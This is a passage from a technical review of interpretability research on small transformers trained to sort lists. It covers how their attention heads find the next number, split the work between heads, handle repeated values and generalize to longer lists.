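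More recently, Gatmiry and colleagues found the same mismatch between attention and output in larger models with two layers and MLPs. Some of these models sort with only the first attention layer. When that layer attends mostly to the wrong number, the model still outputs the right one. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that attention collects a few candidates and that the MLPs and the unembedding matrix select between them. McDougall's model has no MLPs, so its attention heads and unembedding must make this selection.

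### Large jumps

McDougall's model does make mistakes on lists with a large jump between neighbouring numbers. McDougall attributes this to the training lists, which rarely contain such jumps. The average gap between neighbours is about 4.7 when ten numbers are drawn at random from 0 to 50. The chance that a given gap is at least $g$ is

$$\binom{52-g}{10} \Big/ \binom{51}{10},$$

which is 0.5% for a gap of 20 and about 1 in 20,000 for a gap of 30. The dataset of Urdshals and Urdshals has 150,000 lists and so 1.35 million gaps. About 68 of these should be 30 or more, and almost certainly none is 40 or more. Training therefore gives the model almost no reason to get the far end of each row of the QK table right. Random tests would hardly reveal the problem either: a model that failed on every list with a gap of at least 30 would still sort 99.95% of random lists correctly.

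Urdshals and Urdshals measured the effect in their version of McDougall's model. They divided the parts of the QK tables that the model uses into regions and calculated the average loss for the predictions that depend on each. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. In the regions next to the diagonal it was between 0.02 and 0.04, which corresponds to a probability of about 96% to 98%. Three regions further away, which matter only for large gaps, accounted for less than 1% of predictions and had losses between 0.30 and 0.62. A loss of 0.62 corresponds to a probability of about 54%. In one of these three regions, the attention scores increased with distance on average, when they should decrease.

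The idealised table suggests another reason why large jumps are hard. A steep slope helps separate close numbers, and Urdshals and Urdshals found steeper slopes in models trained on lists with smaller gaps. But a steep slope also gives the right answer a very low score when it is far from the current number, and that score may be no higher than those of the numbers the filter is supposed to remove.

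Suppose that a list has six numbers and the model has written the five smallest. Each of these five now appears twice, once in the input and once in the output. Let the slope be 1, let the filter give each of these ten tokens a score of −25, and ignore SEP. The attention then depends on the gap between the fifth number and the sixth:

| Gap | Attention on the right answer | Attention on each earlier number (both copies) |
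|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93.7% | 1.3% |
| 22 | 66.8% | 6.6% |
| 24 | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| 25 | 9.1% | 18.2% |

If the OV circuit only copies, the model is right for every gap up to 24 and wrong from 25 onward. The attention on the right answer falls from 94% to 9% within five steps, because softmax turns a steady fall in the score into an exponential fall in the weight. The first output avoids this problem because at SEP the model hasn't yet written any numbers that it would need to filter out, so a list can start with a large number.

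Qi and Zhong found a small-scale version of this conflict in their model's weights. Their lists leave out only five of the fifteen numbers, so no gap can be larger than 6. A gap of 6 occurs only when all five missing numbers are consecutive and fall between two numbers in the list, as in 0 1 2 8 9 10 11 12 13 14. This is true of nine of the 3,003 possible sorted lists. The QK circuit gives more attention to the current number than to numbers 6 or more above it. This matters only when the next number is exactly 6 above, since it is never further away. In that case the filter fails, and the current number gets more attention than the correct next one.

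The list with the highest loss was an ordering of 0, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. After writing 0, the model must write 6 next, but each of the two 0s in the sequence gets more attention than the 6. The model still sorts this list correctly, whereas McDougall's model got some lists wrong. Qi and Zhong think it succeeds because all nine lists with a gap of 6 appeared in training. That could explain why the model learned to handle these lists, but not how it does so. Copying alone would give 0 a higher logit than 6, so something else must offset this. The direct path from the current token to the logits might do so by lowering the logit of the number the model has just written.

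Gatmiry and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in two-layer models. They trained the models on lists of 4 to 64 numbers, drawn from 1 to 256, and tested them on lists with one large gap. Every model handled gaps up to some size and failed abruptly beyond it, much as in the idealised calculation, although the calculation leaves out the MLPs that these models have. Longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps, so training on them made the models better at sorting numbers that are close together but reduced the largest gap they could handle.

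## How attention heads share the work of sorting

One attention head is enough for next-larger lookup, so a sorting model with two heads has one more than it needs. Urdshals and Urdshals followed two-head models through training to see what the heads do. Their baseline model sorts ten different numbers from 0 to 50. They found two main end states:

- In vocabulary-splitting, each head copies only the numbers in its own stretches of the range.
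- In copy-suppression, one head copies every number, and the other lowers the logit of whatever number it attends to.

The training lists strongly influence which state a model reaches. Randomly drawn lists, where the average gap is about 4.7, led to vocabulary-splitting. Urdshals and Urdshals also removed lists with large gaps until the average gap was about 2.2, and a model trained on the remaining lists ended in copy-suppression.

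### From overlapping heads to specialised ones

In both models, the loss falls steeply in the first hundred or so training steps, and a bright diagonal begins to form in the OV circuits of both heads. For a while the heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers and the loss changes little. Then they start to divide the range between them.

With random lists, training ends with this division. In the final baseline model, one head handles three stretches of the number range and the other handles two, in alternation. The next number in the sorted list determines which head copies it. Excluding the first number of each sorted list, the first head handles about 42% of the predictions and the second about 58%.

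With the closer lists, the heads divide the range into more and smaller stretches, and one head's stretches keep shrinking. Eventually this head stops copying and a negative diagonal forms across its whole OV circuit, while the other head takes over copying for the whole range. The finished model does considerably worse on random lists than the baseline model does on close ones, so it is more specialised to its training data than the baseline is.

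Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that small stretches help a model tell close numbers apart. Suppose the attention scores within a stretch can differ by at most 10. If the stretch covers 50 numbers, the score can fall by only 0.2 per number, so the smaller of two adjacent candidates gets 55% of the attention. If it covers 10 numbers, the score can fall by 1 per number, and the smaller candidate gets 73%.

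Their measurements fit this idea. They multiplied the average slope of each model's QK circuits, relative to the size of the entries, by the average gap in its training lists. The product hardly changed, rising on their fitted line from 0.48 for an average gap of 3 to 0.54 for a gap of 18. The stretches also grew roughly in proportion to the gap. However, they did not test whether altering a trained model's slopes changes which gaps it sorts best.

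### Measuring how simple a solution is

Two heads with separate jobs might seem more complicated than two heads doing the same job. Urdshals and Urdshals argue the opposite, using a measure called the local learning coefficient (LLC). Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by how much room there is to change a model's weights without making its loss much worse. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. In the simplest case,

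$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC. Halving $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so specifying weights that are good enough takes $\lambda$ more bits. A low LLC means that the weights don't have to be very precise.

For example, suppose two models each have two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. If the first model's loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings with loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc around zero. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves the disc's area, so the LLC is 1. If the second model's loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$, the LLC is 1/4, and halving $\varepsilon$ removes only about 16% of the area. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines a simpler solution as one with a smaller learning coefficient, so the second solution is simpler even though both models have the same number of weights.

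In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared LLC estimates with how far they could compress language models from the Pythia family before the loss rose by a set amount. Across models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, those with higher LLCs tended to tolerate less compression.

Researchers estimate the LLC because they can't measure the volume directly. They make many small random changes to the trained weights, while pulling them back towards their starting values, and record the average rise in loss.

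In the baseline sorting model, the LLC rises while the model learns to sort, levels off while the heads overlap, and falls as they divide the range. The loss on random lists also falls during this last stage, so the model gets better at its task while its solution depends less on exact weights. A cruder measure, the rank of the QK and OV circuits, can fall without this improvement. When Urdshals and Urdshals removed normalization from the model, the rank dropped sharply early in training, when accuracy was only 20%. The LLC fell later, when the heads divided the range.

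Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step, may have caused the simplification, so Urdshals and Urdshals trained a model without it. The LLC still fell substantially between steps 1,985 and 10,066 as the heads specialised, although the division between them was noisier and was clear only for numbers below about 20. This model reached the lowest loss of any they trained.

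They conclude that neural networks may naturally prefer simpler solutions. The experiment shows that this simplification doesn't require weight decay, but other parts of the training method can have a similar effect. Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC of an image classifier.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in the LLC comes from the heads dividing the range. The LLC falls slightly even in a one-head model, which has no second head to share the range with. But when Urdshals and Urdshals swapped some neighbouring numbers in the sorted training lists, the heads did not divide the range and the LLC did not fall.

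The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model in training has not reached, so Urdshals and Urdshals rely on whether the estimated LLC rises or falls, not on its exact value. The estimates also depend on the settings of the random search. They looked for settings around which small changes made little difference to the result, but acknowledge that this choice is inexact. The copy-suppression model ends with a considerably lower LLC than the baseline, but the two estimates used different settings and training lists, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a fall within a single run.

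Researchers can also use the LLC to divide training into stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places the boundaries wherever the LLC curve levels off. Urdshals and Urdshals also looked for visible changes in the heatmaps, without which they would not have counted the period of overlapping heads as a separate stage.

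### How suppression can raise confidence

The suppressing head lowers the logit of the right answer, but it makes the model slightly more confident in its answers, which are already correct. Urdshals and Urdshals found this by replacing each head's output in turn with its average. Without the suppressing head, the model sorted just as accurately, but its loss was slightly higher and its probabilities were more spread out.

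This is possible because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. A head can lower the right answer's logit and still raise its probability if it lowers the other logits more. In the earlier example, a model has just written 20, puts 45% of its attention on 21 and 55% on 23, and still gives 21 a logit 2 higher than that of 23. If a second head attends in the same way and lowers each number's logit by 2 times the attention on it, 21 loses 0.9 and 23 loses 1.1, so the lead of 21 grows to 2.2. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of 21 would rise from 88% to 90%.

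The same head would reduce the model's confidence if most of its attention were on the right number. With 80% of its attention on 21 and 20% on 23, it would lower the score for 21 by 1.6 and the score for 23 by 0.4. The two heads in the trained model have similar QK circuits, so the suppressing head probably attends mostly to the right number on many lists. In those cases, its negative diagonal can't explain the extra confidence, which might come from the other entries of its OV circuit or from the normalization that rescales the heads' combined output.

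The name copy-suppression comes from a study of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a head in one of its last layers that works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
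3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Unlike the sorting head, this head spreads the probabilities out and reduces overconfidence. Urdshals and Urdshals explain the difference by proposing that each head adjusts confidence to suit its model's accuracy. A language model often guesses wrong, and confident wrong guesses increase its loss, whereas a sorting model that is always right can lower its loss by becoming more confident.

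That may be true, but the two mechanisms differ more than their shared name suggests. GPT-2's head comes after the layers that make the prediction and responds to that prediction. The sorting model's heads are in the same layer, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output or correct its mistakes. McDougall and colleagues also caution that the effect on confidence might be a side effect rather than the reason the head forms.

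Some language models also learn to copy before they learn to suppress. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, a model with 160 million parameters preferred the right name in only 31.7% of cases, partly because some heads were copying the repeated name. The head that later suppresses this name gave it less than 1% of its attention at that point, and 85% a thousand steps later. Putting the head's final weights into the early model raised accuracy to 68.7%. In the sorting model, however, the answers are already right before suppression begins.

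### Which training lists lead to which end state

The gaps in the closer lists are both smaller on average and more uniform than those in the random lists. The variance of the gaps, which measures how much they differ from one another, is 2.2 in the closer lists and 14.7 in the random ones. To separate the effects of average gap and variance, Urdshals and Urdshals trained two-head models on many other sets of lists. Some of these models reached a third end state, one-head sorting, in which the weights of one head shrink to almost zero.

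| Training lists | Average gap | Variance | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers, large-gap lists removed | 2.0 | 1.6 | One-head sorting |
| | 2.2–2.4 | 2.2–2.7 | Copy-suppression |
| | 2.7–3.3 | 3.9–6.3 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 up to 6–11 | 4.0–5.1 | 2.0–6.8 | One-head sorting |
| Gaps from 2 up to 12–19 | 5.1–5.2 | 7.6–10.5 | Copy-suppression |
| Gaps from 2 up to 21 or more | 5.2 | 10.8–11.0 | Vocabulary-splitting |
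| Random lists of 23 or 25 numbers | 2.0–2.2 | 1.9–2.3 | One-head sorting |
| Random lists of 4 to 22 numbers | 2.3–10.7 | 2.6–65.2 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Ten numbers from 0 to 100 or 200 | 9.4–18.3 | 63.9–265.8 | Vocabulary-splitting |

The lists with fixed gap ranges show most clearly that copy-suppression does not require a small average gap. As the variance increased, the end state of models trained on these lists changed from one-head sorting to copy-suppression and then to vocabulary-splitting, while the average gap stayed close to 5.

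The average and the variance together don't fully determine the outcome. Random lists of 23 numbers have almost the same average and variance as the closer lists of ten, but they led to one-head sorting instead of copy-suppression. The length of the lists or the exact distribution of their gaps must also matter. Lists of only three numbers led to another state, in which one head seems to copy and the other to suppress, but their QK circuits differ.

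Urdshals and Urdshals attribute the pattern to how much a second head helps the model. When the gaps are all similar, one head can do nearly all the sorting, and weight decay shrinks the second. Once the second head's weights are too small for it to dominate its own stretches, it makes small adjustments across the whole range instead. If these adjustments hardly help, its weights shrink almost to zero.

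Their models with more heads fit this explanation. A model trained on random lists first divided the range among its three heads. After about 5,900 steps, the head with the smallest share switched to suppression, and the other two kept dividing the range. A four-head model also developed one suppressing head. Random lists can therefore lead to copy-suppression too if the model has spare heads.

The order of training also matters. When Urdshals and Urdshals continued training the baseline model on the closer lists, it moved to copy-suppression. Training the copy-suppression model further on random lists did not reverse the change. The researchers suggest that a head can lose its stretches gradually but cannot regain them as smoothly.

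The boundaries in the table are approximate. Urdshals and Urdshals identified the end states by looking at the heatmaps. Some sets of lists led to different states with different seeds, and for these the table gives the most common state. They tried three seeds for the baseline model, and the number of stretches varied by at most one. They did not vary the strength of weight decay, although their explanation implies that stronger or weaker decay would move the boundaries.

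Later work on another task gives stronger evidence that training data can select between solutions. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested strings of parentheses. The training data also fitted a simpler rule, that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal. Most models learned this counting rule, and some learned proper nesting. Wang and Murfet then added strings that they expected to raise the LLC of the nesting solution, and all 100 models trained on the new data learned to count. Adding a different kind of string made nesting more common. They had expected this to work by raising the LLC of the counting solution, but it worked by lowering the LLC of the nesting solution.

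## Sorting lists that contain repeated values

Next-larger lookup works only when all the numbers in a list are different. For example, the list 5 3 5 8 should become 3 5 5 8, but after the model writes the first 5, the smallest number above 5 is 8, so it skips the second 5. If the rule also allowed numbers equal to the current one, the model would write 3 forever, because 3 is the smallest number in the list that is at least 3. To sort lists with repeats, a model has to work out whether it has written every copy of the current number.

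### Why one layer without positions fails

Gatmiry and colleagues point out that a single attention layer without positional encodings can't do this, because the model has to keep track of how many copies of each number to write. Two sequences are enough to prove it. Let $t$ be smaller than $u$:

| Sequence so far | Correct next number |
|---|---|
| $t$ $t$ $t$ $u$ SEP $t$ | $t$ |
| $t$ $t$ $u$ SEP $t$ $t$ | $u$ |

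In the first sequence, the model has written one of three copies of $t$ and should write another. In the second, it has written both copies and should move on to $u$. But each sequence contains four copies of $t$, one $u$ and one SEP, and each ends in $t$.

Without positional information, the query depends only on the current token, so it is the same for both sequences. The keys and values also depend only on the tokens, and the order of terms doesn't affect a weighted average, so each head adds the same vector in both cases. An MLP after the attention layer would then receive the same input and produce the same output. The logits are therefore identical, regardless of the number of heads or the size of the matrices, and at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

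The proof compares a list of four numbers with a list of three, so it applies only to models that have to sort lists of both lengths. If every list has four numbers, a sequence of six tokens must consist of the list, SEP and one number of output, so in principle the tokens determine the answer.

### What positions or a second layer add

With positional encodings, a head can tell the copies before SEP from the copies after it. If all lists have the same length, the position of the current token also shows how many numbers are still to come. Qi and Zhong describe a corrected lookup that uses this. Let $r$ be the number of outputs remaining:

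$$\text{next}(t) = \begin{cases} \min\{x \in L : x > t\} & \text{if } L \text{ has at least } r \text{ numbers above } t, \\ t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When sorting the list 5 3 5 8, the model has two outputs left after writing 3 5. Only one number in the list is above 5, so the next output must be another 5. After 3 5 5, one output remains and one number is above 5, so the model writes 8.

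Positions can also make repeated numbers distinct. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Their sorting program places each number by counting the smaller numbers in the list, plus any equal ones that come earlier. In 5 3 5 8, the count is one for the first 5 and two for the second, so they go to different places in the output. The sorting program in *Tracr* (2023), a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, instead adds a small multiple of the position to each number. Adding 0.01 times the position, counted from 0, turns the list into 5, 3.01, 5.02, 8.03, which has no repeats. People wrote both programs by hand, and both use two layers.

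A second layer can do without positional encodings, because the causal mask already separates the input from the output. Tokens before SEP can't attend to it, but tokens after it can. Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, use this in a two-layer construction:

1. In the first layer, each number in the output attends to SEP, and each number in the input attends to copies of itself. The MLP then gives the two groups values with opposite signs.
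2. In the second layer, one head attends to all copies of the current number. Input copies count as +1 and output copies as −1, so the result is positive if any copies are still missing and zero if none are.
3. A second head finds the next larger number and raises its logit by a small amount $\varepsilon$, which decides the answer only when the first head's result is zero.

On the two sequences in the proof, the first head computes $3 - 1 = 2$ and $2 - 2 = 0$, so the model correctly writes $t$ for the first and $u$ for the second.

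Because softmax takes an average, the first head's result is the number of missing copies divided by the number of copies in the whole sequence. Awasthi and Gupta treat it as the number of missing copies and allow $\varepsilon$ to be as large as 1/2. When a list contains $c$ copies of a value and one is missing, the result is $1/(2c-1)$, which is only 1/3 for two copies. The construction therefore needs a smaller $\varepsilon$ than Awasthi and Gupta allow, and a still smaller one for lists with more repeats.

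### Reading off the k-th smallest number

Qi and Zhong found a procedure that doesn't use the previous output. Their bidirectional model has one attention head and no MLPs. It reads a list of one to ten numbers from 0 to 9, with repeats allowed, placed between a start token and an end token. At each position, it outputs the number that belongs there in the sorted list.

Count positions from 0, so that $k = 0$ is the smallest number. For a list $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$, define

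$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min(0,\, a_i - x) + (k + 0.5)\,x .$$

The value of $x$ that makes $f_k(x)$ largest is the $k$-th number in the sorted list. The slope of $f_k$ shows why. Each term $\min(0, a_i - x)$ is flat while $x$ is below $a_i$ and falls with slope −1 once $x$ is above it. Between listed values, the slope of the whole function is therefore

$$k + 0.5 - (\text{how many listed numbers are below } x).$$

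When $x$ is to the left of the $k$-th number, at most $k$ listed numbers are below $x$, so the slope is at least 0.5. When $x$ is to the right of it, at least $k+1$ are below, so the slope is at most −0.5. The function therefore rises up to the $k$-th number and falls after it. The extra 0.5 ensures that the slope is never zero, so there is only one maximum. Repeats need no special treatment, because a number that occurs three times lowers the slope by 3 instead of 1.

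For the list 2 5 5 9, the values are:

| $x$ | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1(x)$ | 3 | 4 | **4.5** | 3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| $f_2(x)$ | 5 | 8 | **9.5** | 9 | 8 | 7.5 |
| $f_3(x)$ | 7 | 12 | 14.5 | 15 | 16 | **16.5** |

The maxima are at 5, 5 and 9, as they should be. Between 5 and 9, three listed numbers are below $x$, so the slope is $1.5 - 3 = -1.5$ for $k = 1$, $-0.5$ for $k = 2$ and $+0.5$ for $k = 3$.

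Statisticians use the same function, with its sign reversed, to estimate quantiles. The quantile loss for a fraction $\tau$ adds $\tau$ for each unit by which a guess $x$ falls short of a data point and $1 - \tau$ for each unit by which it exceeds one. When $\tau = 1/2$, the guess with the lowest total loss is the median. Summing the loss over the list with $\tau = (k+0.5)/n$ gives $-f_k(x)$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on $x$, so the guess with the lowest total loss is the number with the highest $f_k$.

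### How the weights compute it

The model has a logit for each possible output from 0 to 9, and Qi and Zhong argue that at position $k$ these ten logits follow $f_k(0), \dots, f_k(9)$, apart from scaling and shifts. Each part of the formula has a counterpart in the weights:

| Part of $f_k$ | What the weights do |
|---|---|
| $\min(0, a_i - x)$ | Attending to a number changes the logits along a line with a bend at that number |
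| The sum over the list | The head attends almost equally to all numbers from 0 to 8 |
| $(k+0.5)\,x$ | Attending to the start token favours larger outputs, and the attention it gets grows with $k$ |

Each OV curve is nearly straight on either side of its bend, with about the same two slopes for every token. The function $\min(0, a_i - x)$ is flat to the left of $a_i$, but the OV curves rise to a peak at $a_i$ because a multiple of $x$ has been added to each. If that multiple is the same for every token, it adds the same amount to a given logit for every list, because attention weights sum to 1. Another part of the model can then cancel it.

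The attention paid to the start token, relative to the numbers 0 to 8, grows almost linearly with position, as the term $(k + 0.5)\,x$ requires. This also explains how one set of weights handles lists of different lengths. A longer list reduces the attention on every token by the same factor, which shrinks the differences between logits but does not change which one is highest.

There are two exceptions. The head attends less to the number 9 than to the others, but 9 isn't needed, since $\min(0, 9 - x)$ is zero for every possible output. At the first position, the head attends more to smaller numbers, so it seems to find the minimum directly.

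Weiss and colleagues saw signs of a similar procedure in 2021. Their RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but bidirectional models with one layer averaged 99.0% accuracy with one head and 99.9% with two. Attention in these models was fairly uniform, and Weiss and colleagues suggested that the models count how often each number occurs and work out the output from the counts, as in bucket sort. Their models had MLPs that could turn the counts into the output, whereas Qi and Zhong's model does everything by adding up curves.

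Both procedures rely on a small set of possible numbers. With only ten possible values, ten counts describe any list completely, however long it is, and the model can learn a separate curve for each value. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, prove that the situation is very different when the numbers can take any value in a continuous range. Softmax attention can retrieve the item with the highest score cheaply, but to retrieve the one with the $k$-th highest score, for $k \geq 2$, to within an error $\epsilon$, the feed-forward layers need at least on the order of

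$$\epsilon^{\,1 - \frac{T-k-1}{m+1}}$$

parameters, where $T$ is the length of the list and $m$ is the size of the head's vectors. For the ninth-highest of 100 items and vectors with nine entries, the exponent is −8, so halving the error multiplies this minimum by 256. The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed set of ten numbers, but it suggests that the procedure would not extend cheaply to arbitrary decimals.

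### Where the models switch too early or too late

Qi and Zhong also trained a causal model on lists with repeats. Its task looks easier, because every list has exactly ten numbers and the model can use its earlier outputs. At first they trained on lists of random digits, and the causal model did badly on lists with many repeats, especially of neighbouring numbers, such as five 0s and five 1s. Near the middle of the output, it often wrote 0 instead of 1, or 1 instead of 0.

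Lists with at most two different values are very rare in random data. Only 46,000 of the 10 billion possible lists of ten digits qualify, so 5 million random lists would include about 23 of them. Qi and Zhong therefore made harder training lists by first choosing a smaller set of allowed numbers, then drawing the whole list from it. Two thirds of the time, they picked a random probability and included each number from 0 to 9 with that probability. Otherwise, they picked two random numbers and allowed those two and every number between them. With the second method alone, about 6% of all training lists are drawn from just two neighbouring numbers.

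They tested each model on 4,000 random lists and 4,000 hard ones:

| Model | Loss | Random lists | Hard lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Causal | 0.015 | 98.6% | 96.8% |

A further million hard lists turned up two that the bidirectional model got wrong. These are in the first two rows below, followed by two of the causal model's mistakes:

| List, in sorted order | Model's output |
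|---|---|
| 0 9 9 9 9 9 9 9 | 0 **5** 9 9 9 9 9 9 |
| 8 8 9 9 9 9 9 9 9 9 | 8 **9** 9 9 9 9 9 9 9 9 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 9 9 9 9 9 | 1 1 1 1 1 **8** 9 9 9 9 |
| 8 8 8 8 8 8 9 9 9 9 | 8 8 8 8 8 8 **8** 9 9 9 |

Each of the four lists contains only two different numbers, and every mistake is right beside the switch from one to the other. Two of the wrong outputs, the 5 and the 8 in the third row, aren't in the list. Next-larger lookup would not produce them, since it only copies numbers from the list.

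Qi and Zhong don't explain why the switch is hard, but an explanation can be inferred from $f_k$. In the last row, the mistake is at $k = 6$. Six listed numbers are below 9, so the slope between 8 and 9 is $6.5 - 6 = 0.5$, and 9 should lead by 0.5. If the head gives each 8 about 10% too much attention, the six 8s count as 6.6, the slope becomes −0.1, and the model writes a seventh 8. The correct answer's lead stays at 0.5 however many copies there are, while the small errors from the copies add up. The excess attention per copy that the model can tolerate without a mistake therefore falls from 50% with one 8 to about 8% with six.

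Softmax also averages over the list instead of summing. With $n$ numbers, each gets at most $1/n$ of the attention, which reduces the lead from 0.5 to at most $0.5/n$, in units set by the slope of the OV curves. With ten numbers, the lead is at most 0.05, so small irregularities elsewhere in the model can change the answer. A slope of 0.5 also makes $f_k$ rise slowly all the way from 0 to 9 in the first row of the table, so a slight bump in the curves could make the model output 5.

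*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves a related result for causal transformers. If a second sequence is the same as the first but repeats the last token once more, the model's final vectors for the two become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer, provided that the influence of the positional encodings fades with distance. The extra copy therefore becomes harder to detect. However, that result concerns growing sequences, and these lists have at most ten numbers.

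### Why the causal model did worse

Qi and Zhong suspect that the causal model mixes the two procedures. In its QK circuit, the numbers from 0 to 4 attend to one another about equally, as reading off the $k$-th smallest requires. The numbers from 5 to 9 attend partly to larger numbers, as in next-larger lookup. The lookup pattern appears early in training. The model then starts switching to uniform attention, but completes the switch only for the smaller numbers.

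The proposed explanation is that next-larger lookup is easier to start learning but harder to get right when numbers repeat. The causal model has access to its previous output, so it starts learning the lookup and gets stuck partway through. The bidirectional model has no previous output to use, so it can only learn the other procedure.

To test this, they trained a causal model whose query did not depend on the number it had just written. The loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003, and accuracy rose to 100%. Its OV curves had the same bent shape as those of the bidirectional model. The improvement is good evidence that including the previous output in the query had led training towards a worse solution.

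The test didn't remove the previous output completely, because that output could still affect the logits through the direct path. In Qi and Zhong's code, the fixed query is also the same at every position, so the head can't increase its attention to the start token relative to the listed numbers as $k$ grows. The term $(k+0.5)\,x$ must then come from somewhere else, such as the direct path from the position vectors. They also report results for only one model of each kind, so it is unclear how much the comparison depends on the seed.

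Two other changes helped the ordinary causal model. Clipping the loss on each prediction at 0.02, so that training favoured good results everywhere over perfect ones, raised accuracy to 99.5% on random lists and 97.1% on hard ones. Also increasing the size of the model's vectors from 56 to 300 eliminated the remaining mistakes seen in testing. The causal model can therefore learn to sort lists with repeats, at least well enough to pass these tests.

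### Using repeats to test a sorting model

A model can handle most repeats without counting copies. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers under constraints that let them be converted into Python code. One two-layer program got more than 99% of individual tokens right when sorting short lists with repeats. Its code contains many rules of thumb. For example, one head checks for a 1 when filling the first two places and for a 4 when filling later ones. If that number is in the list, the head makes it a more likely output. This often works because small numbers usually come early in a sorted list, but the head doesn't count how many copies there are.

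Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, tested models of this kind on every possible input. Their sorting task uses lists of one to six numbers from 0 to 4, which makes 19,530 lists in all. Of five models trained with different seeds, only one sorted every list correctly.

One clear example comes from a simpler task, in which the model labels each number in a list with how often it occurs. One program scored 100% on its test sample but failed on a list of seven 4s, answering 6 at every position. Its code counted the seven copies correctly, but 7 was not among its possible answers because no number in the training data had occurred seven times. A second model with the same architecture failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible lists, and each of those 42 contained a number six or seven times. After Lee and colleagues added examples with large counts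 to the training data, models from all five seeds got every list right.

Repeats in the training data also affect how well models sort lists longer than those they trained on. Awasthi and Gupta trained two-layer models without positional encodings on lists of up to 20 numbers from 1 to 100, most of them no longer than five. Only about 10% of random lists of five contain a repeat, whereas a random list of 100 has so many that it contains only about 63 different numbers. They also trained some models on a second task, naming the number that follows a given one in sorted order. With this task, a model sorted 52.4% of lists of 100 numbers correctly, and changing 10% of the training lists to include more repeats raised this to 92.6%. Without it, accuracy stayed close to zero even with the added repeats.

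Awasthi and Gupta also tried an extra task that seems better suited to repeats, in which the model sees copies of two numbers and names the one that occurs less often. Models trained with this task did worse on long lists than models with no extra task. Awasthi and Gupta suggest that an extra task helps most when it matches the procedure the model already tends to learn, which in these models is finding the minimum and then the next larger number.

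## Two solutions to the same sorting task, and which one handles longer lists

When all the numbers in a list are different, one attention layer is enough to sort them. Gatmiry and colleagues trained models with two layers and found that the random starting weights determine whether a trained model uses the second layer. Both kinds of model are equally accurate at the training length, but those that use the second layer can also sort lists many times longer than any in training, while the others fail on longer lists.

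### One task, two solutions

The models have no positional encoding and two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP. In the main experiments they sort 16 different numbers, drawn at random from 1 up to a limit such as 128, 256 or 512. Each run trains on 4,096 new lists per step for 60,000 steps, or about 246 million lists in all. The models reach 100% accuracy early on, and training continues until the loss is close to zero.

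Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained model, keeping the MLP that follows it. Some models still sorted every list correctly and others got almost every list wrong, with nothing in between. Removing the first attention layer instead reduced accuracy to zero in every model. The researchers call a model single-stage if it works without the second attention layer, and two-stage if it needs that layer.

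Accuracy at the training length doesn't show which solution a model has learned. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) saw a similar split in addition in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained models from hundreds of seeds on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results formed a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. Single-layer models failed on the longer numbers regardless of width, despite perfect accuracy at the training lengths. Seeds can also matter after further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) report a sevenfold spread in how well 278 models with similar losses generalized on a new task.

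The two-stage models got nearly every number right at every list length up to the size of the number range, while the single-stage models became less accurate as the lists grew. The longest test is easier than it sounds because a list of 256 different numbers from 1 to 256 contains all of them. The next number is always one more than the current one, so a model could get it right without looking at the list. Lists of intermediate length are a better test because the model has to work out which numbers are missing.

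### Longer lists are more crowded

If the range of possible numbers stays the same, the numbers in a longer list must be closer together. For $K$ different numbers drawn from 1 to $N$, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1},$$

and the chance that a given gap is exactly 1 is $K/N$. With $N = 256$, this gives:

| Numbers in the list | Average gap | Gaps of exactly 1 |
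|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

A single gap of 1 is common even in training, since a random list of 16 numbers contains about one on average. Clusters of close numbers are much rarer. About one in 8,400 lists of 16 numbers contains five or more consecutive integers, compared with about 15% of lists of 64. A model can therefore reach a very low training loss without learning to sort clusters reliably, which starts to matter on longer lists.

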